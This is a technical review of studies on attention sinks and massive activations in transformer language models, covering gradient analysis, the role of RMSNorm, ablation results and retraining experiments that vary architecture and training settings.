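The gradient of a token's value vector is a sum of the gradients at the outputs of the tokens that attend to it, each weighted by attention. For an attention sink, almost every weight is large. If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink 90% of their attention and their gradients all have length 1, the sum has length 900 when the gradients point the same way and about 28 when they point in unrelated directions. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, if the average gradient is the same at every position, the expected squared length of the sum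 is at least the square of the sink's total attention times the squared length of that average gradient.

The length of $v_s$ does not appear in the formula, so a sink can receive a very large gradient even if it contributes almost nothing to the model's output.

Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the normalized input of each attention block in four pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models they trained themselves. In most models, the first token's gradient was 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens, taking the median ratio across layers. The excess came mainly from the value path and to a lesser extent from the key path. The first token's query has a gradient of exactly zero, because the token can attend only to itself whatever its query is.

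For the pretrained models, these gradients were computed on a test batch after training, so they don't show how large the concentration was when the massive activations first formed.

### How RMSNorm weakens a gradient

Before the gradient reaches the residual stream, it passes backward through RMSNorm. Let $r = \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$ be the root mean square of the coordinates of $h$, so that the normalized vector is $\tilde h = h/r$. A small change to $h$ along its own direction leaves $\tilde h$ as it was. A small change $\delta$ perpendicular to $h$ leaves $r$ almost unchanged and moves $\tilde h$ by $\delta/r$. The matrix of derivatives is therefore

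$$\frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the component along $h$ and keeps the rest. With the learned factors $\gamma$ included, the gradient that reaches the residual stream satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right\rVert \le \frac{\max_k|\gamma_k|}{r}\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde h}\right\rVert$$

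If the input vector to RMSNorm is ten times as long, at most a tenth as much gradient passes back through it. In Llama 2 7B, a sink token with the two largest activations has a root mean square, $r$, of about 46, so RMSNorm multiplies its gradient by about 0.02, ignoring the learned factors. For an ordinary token with an $r$ of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.3, about 150 times as large. This difference would more than offset a gradient 10 to 100 times the usual size.

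Measurements within the attention blocks agree with this calculation. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient inside the block grew most at the first token, in the layers where that token's residual vector was longest. RMSNorm also shrank the gradient most there. When the result was added to the gradient that bypasses the block, the total usually had nearly the same length as before.

The bound describes the effect of a long vector but does not explain why training would produce one. The loss has no term that penalizes large gradients. RMSNorm also removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$, so the block that follows it does not directly push training to lengthen the whole vector. Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation, in which Adam keeps enlarging one component of the vector. They also rely on normalization weakening the gradient, but they treat the weak gradient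 as an obstacle that Adam overcomes, while Chen and colleagues regard it as the benefit of the long vector.

### Weakening the gradient directly

If massive activations grow in response to concentrated gradients, they should shrink when something else weakens those gradients. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which rescales each value vector before attention combines the values:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

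$C$ starts near the typical squared length of a value vector and can then change for each head during training. If a sink's value vector has length $\sqrt C/10$, V-scale reduces its gradient to 1–3% of the original size, depending on the gradient's direction. A value vector of length $\sqrt C$ keeps 50–100% of its gradient. V-scale therefore acts mostly on sinks. It does not change how the model computes attention scores from queries and keys.

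Models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters were trained on 10 to 26 billion tokens of web text, with and without V-scale. The models with V-scale still had attention sinks, and slightly more of them in some layers. Their residual vector for the first token was clearly shorter than in the models without V-scale, as were the vectors that the feed-forward blocks added to it. The first token still had the largest gradients, but by a smaller margin.

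The change also made the models easier to compress. Storing numbers in 8 bits with one fixed range for all tokens works badly when a few activations are huge, because the range must be wide enough for them. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter models. The retrieval test asks the model to find one fact hidden in 2,048 tokens of text:

| Measure | Standard | V-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 16-bit | 22.84 | 22.83 |
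| Perplexity, 8-bit, separate range for each token | 23.16 | 23.04 |
| Perplexity, 8-bit, one fixed range | 33.55 | 25.46 |
| Retrieval, 16-bit | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Retrieval, 8-bit, separate range for each token | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Retrieval, 8-bit, one fixed range | 1.5% | 79.4% |

V-scale also makes the sink's already short value vector about 100 times shorter in the example above. The model might then need massive activations less because it can get a near-zero value more easily. To rule out this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a control that changed the gradients but not the forward computation. This control also kept the sinks and suppressed the massive activations.

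The control is strong evidence that gradients on the value path contribute to massive activations, but it doesn't establish that the activations serve to regulate those gradients. The same gradients help train the early feed-forward blocks that write the massive activations, so weakening the gradients could also remove part of what builds the activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the optimizer and numerical precision may also play a role.

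### What stops the growth

The bound on the gradient sets no upper limit on activations, since a larger vector would always weaken the gradient further. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) looked for what limits activations in a 51-million-parameter model and in checkpoints of the Pythia models, and found that weight decay has a large influence.

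In one experiment, a small model resumed training from a point near the peak of its activations. Without weight decay, the median activation at the sink token kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

The peak of the largest activation depended on the strength of the decay, $\lambda$. A simple balance reproduces the pattern. Suppose that an activation of size $m$ is proportional to the length of the weights that write it, that training pushes those weights up at a rate $c/m$, and that decay pulls them down at a rate $\lambda m$. Growth stops when the two are equal:

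$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

Four times as much decay should halve the peak, which is close to what McClendon and colleagues measured. They chose the rate $c/m$ to fit those measurements, so the agreement is not an independent test. The period before the peak provides a better test because decay matters less then. The same rate implies that the weights should grow with the square root of time during that period, and they did. The residual vector in OLMo grew linearly instead, but the models also differ in size and design.

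The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline. At the usual decay strength, the largest activation shrank even though the weights that write it kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

Measurements by McClendon and colleagues support the idea that Adam helps produce the large channels. In Pythia, the loss gradient increases the weights behind these channels at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the weight decay rate of 0.01, so the channels would shrink with the raw gradients alone. After Adam rescales the gradients, the growth exceeds the decay. They also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, which had none of the usual outliers.

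They also tested the gradient bound by removing large channels of the sink token one at a time. The gradient multiplied by $r$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if the gradient is inversely proportional to $r$. But removing even the largest channel changed $r$ by only about 5%, so the test covers a very narrow range of $r$.

A different experiment gives better evidence that training regulates the size of the whole vector. McClendon and colleagues enlarged either the largest channel or the 16 largest channels, with the same effect on $r$, and then resumed training. Within a few hundred steps, training had removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, even though enlarging the single channel had turned the vector 11 times as far from its original direction.

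Chance appears to determine which channels become spike channels. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained with different random seeds, had no channel in common among their three largest. In one of them, the three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. They accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end, as most of the other large channels faded. McClendon and colleagues could not predict which of the early candidates would stay large, because Adam's rescaled gradients supported those that did and those that faded about equally.

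## What happens when massive activations are removed from a trained model

To test whether a trained model depends on its massive activations, researchers remove them while the model processes text, then measure its predictions or its attention. Measurements during training can show how the activations grow, but not whether the finished model depends on them. When the activations are removed, some models collapse and others barely change. Even when a model collapses, the test doesn't show whether losing the attention sinks caused it.

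### Setting the activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the output of the layer where they first appear. This is layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and layer 4 in Llama 2 13B. They replaced the activations either with zero or with their average over 100 text sequences, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The table gives perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question sets:

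| Model | Change | Wikipedia | Web text | Books | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

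Three of the question sets offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing two numbers in the larger model, or at most four in the smaller one, left both models scoring no better than chance on these tests. The infinite perplexity probably comes from numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with the opening marker included, they measured a perplexity of 8,977 on Wikipedia text.

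Together, the two replacements show that the model depends on these activations being large but not on their small variations between texts, so in that sense they work as a constant. Replacing them with their means is weak evidence on its own because it changes them so little. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest vary by only about 5.5% between texts. If they rise and fall together, as the quadratic formula predicts, RMSNorm removes even this variation before any block uses the vector.

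Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested image models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that represent no part of the image. In the largest version of one such model, all the massive activations sit in one register. After every layer, the researchers replaced the whole vector of every register, not just the massive activations, with that vector's average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four model sizes.

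These tests measure predictions but not attention, so they can't show that zeroing does its damage by removing the sinks. Heads might lose the sink and spread their attention over ordinary tokens. Or they might keep attending to the first token, whose value vector is no longer near zero, and copy that vector to every position. Later layers might also depend on the constant that sinks add to the attention output.

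### Why zero is an extreme setting

Zero is a very unusual value for a massive activation. For the largest one, zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean in Llama 2 7B and more than 87 in Llama 2 13B. During training, the later layers never received a first-token vector with a zero in that position, so they could not learn to process it properly.

As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. But in Llama 2 7B, such an activation averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is a normal value for it. The control therefore doesn't show whether the model would still work if other activations were changed as much as the massive ones were. A fairer control would shift a few ordinary activations by 1,000 or 2,000.

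Zeroing the two spikes also changes all the other coordinates, because RMSNorm rescales the whole vector. Suppose the other coordinates are all about 0.2 in size. With the spikes in place, RMSNorm shrinks them to about 0.004. Without the spikes, the vector's length is only about 13, so RMSNorm multiplies it by 5 and these coordinates become about 1. Later blocks therefore receive the first token's ordinary content at more than 200 times its usual strength. This content determines the token's keys and values in every head and also enters the feed-forward blocks.

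Researchers often replace an activation with its value from another text to avoid putting the model in an unnatural state, but a massive activation has the same value in nearly every text. They could instead start a text with one of the few tokens that do not develop massive activations in first position, but these tokens have poorly trained embeddings, which could cause other problems.

The streaming experiment by Xiao and colleagues removed the sink without directly changing any activation, by dropping the first tokens from the cache. This raised Llama 2 13B's perplexity on a long book to 5,158, close to the 4,759 on books after zeroing the massive activations. Losing access to the sink token can therefore hurt predictions about as much as removing its massive activations.

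In Falcon 7B, dropping the first tokens from the cache raised perplexity by only about half, but Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations raised it from 22.07 to 167.36 on books. Zeroing may do more harm because later tokens can still attend to the altered token, whereas in the cache experiment they cannot. But zeroing also removes Falcon 7B's massive activations on some later words, which the cache experiment leaves in place while those words are in the window.

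### Models that barely change

Owen and colleagues applied both replacements to a much wider range of models. They calculated separate means for first tokens and later tokens, since the activations differ greatly in size between the two. Their results on Wikipedia text, with the opening marker included, were as follows:

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
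| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
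| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean did almost no harm in any model, but the effect of zeroing them ranged from none to severe. A model that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama 2. After zeroing, Mistral and Gemma 7B gave the correct tokens far less probability than such uniform guessing would.

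Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. They describe a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to be most harmful when the activations rise abruptly, stay level and fall abruptly, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B, the activations grow in several steps and zeroing them does little harm. Gemma 7B is an exception, because zeroing is disastrous even though its activations spike in the last layer.

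The pattern may arise because the test changes only the layer where massive activations first appear. If later blocks add to the same channels, they may rebuild much of what was removed. A small rise in perplexity would then show that the model recovered from the change, not that it can run without massive activations. Measuring the activations again in later layers would test this explanation.

Ran-Milo and colleagues cut GPT-2's attention to its first token by about a third when they removed the influence of three massive channels on the keys. Zeroing GPT-2's massive activations raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 30.42 to 30.57. If zeroing also weakens the sink by about a third, GPT-2 can lose that much of its sink with little increase in perplexity, but no one has measured both effects in the same run.

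The effect of removing a massive activation can also depend on where in the model it occurs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that use softmax attention in some layers and linear attention, which takes less computation, in others. In one model, suppressing the activation spikes that appear just before a softmax attention layer cut the average score on ten tasks from 35.7 to between 23.1 and 25.7, while suppressing the plateaus between these spikes raised it slightly.

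The damage was greatest on a test where the model had to find a fact hidden in a long passage. The score fell from 40.6% to between 9.2% and 23.0%. On questions about everyday physical situations, the score fell only from 66.6% to between 62.4% and 64.4%. This suggests that the harm comes largely from disrupted attention, since retrieving a fact requires heads to attend to the right place. But benchmark scores alone don't show whether the heads lost a sink or gained a harmful value vector.

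### Removing the feed-forward output

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured attention after removing massive activations. Instead of zeroing individual channels, they removed the entire output of selected feed-forward blocks at the opening marker. If $h$ is the marker's residual vector before a layer, the vector after it becomes

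$$h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)$$

without the feed-forward term. The other tokens keep their feed-forward outputs.

In Llama 3 8B, removing this output in the first layer reduced the sink ratio from its normal 85–100% to zero in every layer. The marker's vector, which normally grows to hundreds of times the length of the other tokens' vectors, stayed within twice their length.

This experiment gives stronger evidence for a causal link than the perplexity tests, but it also removes the thousands of other coordinates in the block's output. Oh and colleagues also found that massive activations in this model first appear in the second layer's feed-forward block. Removing the first block's output may therefore prevent the marker's vector from reaching the direction that triggers the second block. The marker would then lose both its spikes and the early changes that set it apart from other tokens, and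 either loss could explain the missing sink.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, their sink-creation test, on Llama 3 8B. They made the attention output of the token at index 10 differ more strongly from the average. With a factor of 30, later tokens attended to it more. This experiment has the same limitation, because the change comes before the block that writes the massive activations and so affects everything that follows from the token's unusual direction.

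Some models produce massive activations in more than one stage. To remove them, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to cut the feed-forward outputs of layers 4 and 5 in Qwen2 7B, and of layers 1, 6, 7 and 8 in Pythia 410M (counting from 1). Removing a single stage had only a partial effect on the representations. This supports the idea that some models can rebuild their massive activations after a single early zeroing.

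Removing massive activations did not always remove the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that sinks sometimes persisted after compression, the other effect they studied, was gone. These exceptions presumably include Qwen2 7B or Pythia 410M, since the sink vanished completely in Llama 3 8B. If even one model keeps its sink, massive activations can't be necessary for high attention in every trained model.

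### Compression follows from one long vector

Compression here means that a few directions account for most of the total size of a text's token vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put these vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and calculate its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of their squared shares is

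$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_l \sigma_l^2}$$

It is low when one direction dominates and high when many directions contribute equally.

They proved that one very long vector forces the entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is at least as large as the total squared projection of the rows onto any single direction. Choosing the direction of $x_0$ gives

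$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i \ge M$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The leading direction's share is therefore at least $M/(M+R)$. If 1,000 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1 and the first token's vector has length 100, this share is at least 10,000/11,000, or 91%. If the first token's vector has length 1,000, it is at least 99.9%.

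In Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 after the ablation instead of dropping to 0.02. This agrees with the theorem, but the matrix used to measure entropy includes the sink token's own vector, and that one long row lowers the entropy even if all the other vectors stay the same. To learn whether massive activations also compress the information about ordinary tokens, researchers would have to leave the sink token out of the matrix.

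Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on these results to propose a broader theory in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine individual predictions. The theorem supports only the link between massive activations and compression. It does not imply that a long vector gets more attention, because attention heads receive the vector only after normalization.

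Measurements across layers also suggest that the length of the marker's vector is less closely linked to sinks than to entropy. In six models, layer-to-layer changes in this length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later. Llama 3 8B weakens both averages because its marker's vector is long in almost every layer, so the length changes very little.

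A gentler intervention on Pythia 410M gave a similar result. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the largest values in the marker's vector, then lowered the cap. Entropy rose and attention to the marker tended to fall, though less predictably. They suggest the irregularity may be partly due to their sink score, which counts a head only if it passes a threshold.

Normalization is another reason a sink could survive a large reduction in its spikes and then weaken quickly as they approach ordinary size. The two spikes in Llama 2 7B have a combined length of 2,968. If the other coordinates are again assumed to have a combined length of 13, shrinking both spikes tenfold would still leave them with 99.8% of the vector's squared length, so the sink key should hardly change. A hundredfold reduction would leave them with 84%. Clipping reduces only the values above the limit, so it can also change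 the ratio between the spike channels and therefore the vector's direction.

### Sweeping the gating channel

Mao and colleagues controlled the massive activations of Llama 3.2 1B by changing one number, the first token's value in channel 894 at the input to the step-up block. They ran the model on ten natural sentences, set this number to values between −25 and 25, and changed nothing else. They measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer, averaged over all heads and positions.

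| Value in channel 894 | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (normal) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | About 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | About 0.46 |

The fall was consistent across sentences, with a standard deviation below 0.03 at every setting. Massive activations were present at 25 and absent at −25. Mao and colleagues conclude that changing this channel in a sink token can adjust the attention the token receives.

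The experiment supports that conclusion, but it also counts against the broader claim that a single channel controls whether massive activations appear. In the example with random tokens, the tokens after the first had values of up to about 1 in this channel, and none developed massive activations. If this channel alone controlled massive activations, giving the first token a value near 1 should remove its massive activations and, on the usual account, weaken its sink. But the sink kept its full strength at such values, and even at −2.5.

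The rest of the first token's vector must therefore matter too. The block's main unit responds to a weighted sum over all 2,048 input channels, and channel 894 is only the largest contributor. If the gate and up rows of this unit are nearly parallel, the spike is roughly proportional to

$$(c+b)^2 \quad\text{for } c > -b$$

and close to zero below that point. Here $c$ is the value in channel 894, and $b$ is the combined contribution of the other channels on the same scale.

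If $b$ were zero, the spike would vanish once $c$ reached zero. Suppose instead that $b$ is 5 for a first token and close to zero for other tokens. Setting $c$ to zero would then reduce a normal spike of 400 at $c = 8.81$ to $400 \times (5/13.81)^2$, or about 52, which could still dominate the normalized vector and preserve the sink. To cancel the other channels, the value in channel 894 would have to fall to about −5, which is within the range where Mao and colleagues saw the drop.

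The value of 5 is only an illustration. Another possible explanation is that the sink in this layer doesn't need massive activations, and a strongly negative input disrupts it in some other way. Negative values activate different units in the block, so its output may be abnormal as well as free of spikes. Mao and colleagues illustrate the presence and absence of massive activations only at 25 and −25, far from the range that would distinguish the two explanations. Plotting the size of the spike at settings between −7.5 and 1 would show whether the spike disappears before the sink does.

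The random-input experiment by Mao and colleagues is compatible with this criticism because it showed only that a very large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations. The sweep suggests that such a value is not necessary when the other channels come from a real first token.

Even at the lowest settings, the first token's attention stayed at about 0.46. If attention were spread evenly, it would be 0.29 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.18 for one of 20. This suggests that the sink weakened but remained. The measurement covers only the next layer, so the sink could grow or disappear in later layers.

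### Restoring the sink without massive activations

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that attention sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, as Barbero and colleagues had proposed, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

This second kind of mixing is a risk because a head that places 90% of its attention on one token could copy that token's content to every position. Suppose the sink and an ordinary token have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the head adds the sink's value to the ordinary token with a weight of 0.9. If the value is a full copy of the sink's vector, the cosine between the ordinary token and the sink rises from 0 to 0.67. If the value is a tenth as long, the cosine rises only to 0.09. In most models, massive activations limit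 this mixing by making the sink's normalized vector sparse, and the value matrices map that sparse vector to nearly zero.

Massive activations can also limit how much other tokens change the sink token's vector. For example, an attention block can add information from earlier words to the vector of a period in the middle of a text. But if the period's vector has a length of 930, adding a vector of length 1 changes its direction by at most 0.06 degrees. This protection is unnecessary for the first token because the causal mask already prevents it from receiving anything from later tokens.

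In the paper's most informative experiment, the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely and then also removed the sink token's value vector, and attention sinks returned. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for high attention in the models tested, as long as something else stops the sink token from writing its content into the other tokens.

Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so removing the sink token's value vector doesn't change them in the same layer. The recovery must therefore come through later layers, whose queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier heads.

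This could happen in at least two ways. Without the sink's value, ordinary tokens no longer take on its content, so their keys remain distinct from the sink's and their queries stay closer to normal. The first token also attends to itself, so if the intervention removes its value there too, its residual vector changes, and its key could then become a better match for the queries. Restoring the value only for the first token's attention to itself, while keeping it hidden from later tokens, would separate the two effects.

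This result and the Llama 3 8B ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. In that ablation, the sink disappeared along with the massive activations, but the researchers did not set the marker's value vector to zero. Removing the massive activations might have given the marker an ordinary value vector, which then disrupted the later layers and eliminated the sink. Repeating the ablation with the marker's value vector set to zero would test this.

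Removing the sink's value would also help explain why zeroing massive activations damages Llama 2 so much. If this restored both the sink and the model's perplexity, much of the damage would have come from content that the altered token added to the other tokens. If the sink returned but perplexity stayed high, the model would need something else that massive activations provide, such as the constant contribution to the attention output.

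## Retraining experiments that separate sinks from massive activations

The later layers of a trained model have adapted to massive activations, so removing them can damage the model even if the sinks don't depend on them. Training a new model with a different design avoids this problem because all the weights can adapt. If the new model develops sinks but no massive activations, sinks can form without them.

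### One change at a time

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one setting in each run. The baseline has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head, and it reads up to 4,096 tokens at once. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, far fewer than the original Llama models. (The paper's list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which would be only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

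They then measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio on a different collection of web text. Their sink ratio covers the first half of a 64-token text, not just the first token. They give one result per setting, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
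| Sandwich normalization | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Conditional gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

The three changes to normalization made the largest activation 7 to 41 times smaller but left many sinks. Computing the loss only at late positions produced few measured sinks but made the largest activation ten times its usual size. The gate reduced both. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs.

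Most of these models may still have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as a value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median, and only the query-key variant falls below 100.

Much smaller spikes could still shape the sink key, because RMSNorm's output depends only on the relative sizes of the coordinates. If the other coordinates have a combined length of 13, the rough figure used above for Llama 2 7B, a single activation of 520 would make up more than 99.9% of the vector's squared length, and an activation of 92 would make up 98%. The ordinary coordinates may be larger in the retrained models, so knowing whether the spikes still dominate would require comparing them with those models' median activation. The sandwich results show that sinks don't need activations in the thousands, but not that sinks can form without a few dominant channels.

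### Changing the normalization

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each block, applied to its output. If $F$ is the attention or feed-forward computation, the residual vector becomes

$$h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\big)$$

Ignoring the learned factors, the block's output then has length 64, so one block can add at most 64 to any channel. Reaching an activation of 520 takes contributions from at least nine blocks, or a large learned factor in that channel. The limit is not strict in practice, since the Gemma 3 models also normalize block outputs and still develop enormous activations.

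The query-key variant keeps the normalization of the output but normalizes the input only for queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from its low maximum activation of 92 that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But in this design, the value matrix receives the residual vector without normalization, so a massive activation would enter the values at full size. Training could avoid massive activations for that reason alone.

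DynamicTanh provides the best evidence that sinks don't need the mechanism described in earlier sections. It replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)_k = \gamma_k \tanh(\alpha h_k) + \beta_k$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned. The function limits a large coordinate without shrinking the others. With $\alpha = 0.5$, and leaving out $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$, it turns 2,557 into 1 and 0.2 into about 0.1. Two such spikes among 4,094 ordinary coordinates would make up only about 5% of the squared length, compared with nearly all of it after RMSNorm. Massive activations therefore can't turn the first token's vector into a sparse one, yet this model had more sinks than the baseline.

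Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the first token was still the usual sink in the DynamicTanh model, but they did not identify how it attracts attention. Many moderately large coordinates may reach the limits of the tanh function, which would give the first token nearly the same pattern of positive and negative values in every text. That pattern could produce a constant key without any extreme values.

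### Feed-forward blocks and training settings

Trained Llama models produce their massive activations in SwiGLU blocks, but other designs can also produce them:

| Feed-forward design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Two layers with GELU, no gate | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
| None, with more attention blocks instead | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |

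The SwiGLU and GELU models create the spikes in a single step. In the other two, the activations build up over several layers and stay much smaller. The attention-only model has the most sinks and the smallest activations. The GELU model has many more sinks than the baseline, though their spikes are similar in size. Spike size therefore poorly predicts how many heads have sinks.

Training settings also affect sinks and massive activations separately. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and cut the largest activation to 1,848. This is consistent with the effect of normalization, because once massive activations dominate a vector, further growth barely changes its direction.

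Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well optimization is going, because poor learning rates and a lack of weight decay lowered it. However, keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up raised the sink ratio to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7, and the gated model had a perplexity of 10.0 with almost no sinks. So the ratio can't be a general measure of training quality, though it may be informative within one model design.

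### Training only on late positions

In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied which positions in the text counted toward the training loss. The maximum length made little difference. The sink ratio was 42.1% for a model trained on up to 256 tokens and 46.3% for one trained on up to 1,024. But when the loss excluded early positions, the ratio fell sharply:

| Positions that count toward the loss | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
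|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

They conclude that sinks develop mainly to support short-range prediction. On this account, a head that needs only nearby words can ignore distant text by putting its remaining attention on the first token.

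The sink ratio does not fully support this conclusion because it comes from 64-token texts. In the models trained only on late positions, the loss never included those 64 positions. Training shaped them only through the keys and values that later tokens read, so it put little pressure on their queries to use a sink. Tokens after position 1,024 might still attend heavily to the first token, which would make the enormous activations easier to explain.

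The explanation also doesn't account for local heads at late positions. A token at position 3,000 often depends on the words just before it, so a local head there would have a longer stretch of distant text to ignore. Measuring attention from the positions that counted toward the loss would show whether these models really lack sinks. Until someone does this, these models are weak evidence that massive activations can occur without sinks.

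### Small heads

A better example of large spikes with few sinks comes from experiments on head size, in which all positions counted toward the loss. In one set, Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept 32 heads per layer and changed the dimension of each. In another, they also changed the number of heads so that the total dimension stayed at 4,096:

| Dimension per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Sink ratio, total of 4,096 |
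|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 256 | Not tested | 52.1% |

With 512 heads of dimension 8, the largest activation was 1,205, but only 11.0% of heads had a sink. Massive activations are therefore not enough to give most heads a sink. With 32 heads of the same dimension, the largest activation was only 291, so the first set of runs alone could not separate sinks from massive activations.

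The researchers argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from ordinary keys. The size of the scores may matter too. If every entry of a query and a key has a magnitude of 1, their dot product is at most $d_h$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ gives a score of at most $\sqrt{d_h}$. This maximum is 2.8 for a head of dimension 8 and 11.3 for one of dimension 128. A sink needs a score of 3.3 to take 30% of the attention when the other 63 tokens have a score of zero, so a small head would need unusually large queries or keys to pass the threshold.

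The total dimension also has a larger effect than the paper suggests. The paper calls the benefit of adding heads marginal, based on runs with heads of dimension 128, but with heads of dimension 16, going from 32 to 256 heads tripled the sink ratio. The 256-head models also had a lower perplexity (10.4 instead of 10.8), so part of the increase may come from better training overall.

### Giving each head its own key and value

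The changes so far affect how a model forms a sink. A more direct test of the no-op explanation is to give each head another way to write nothing and see whether it still uses a token for that purpose.

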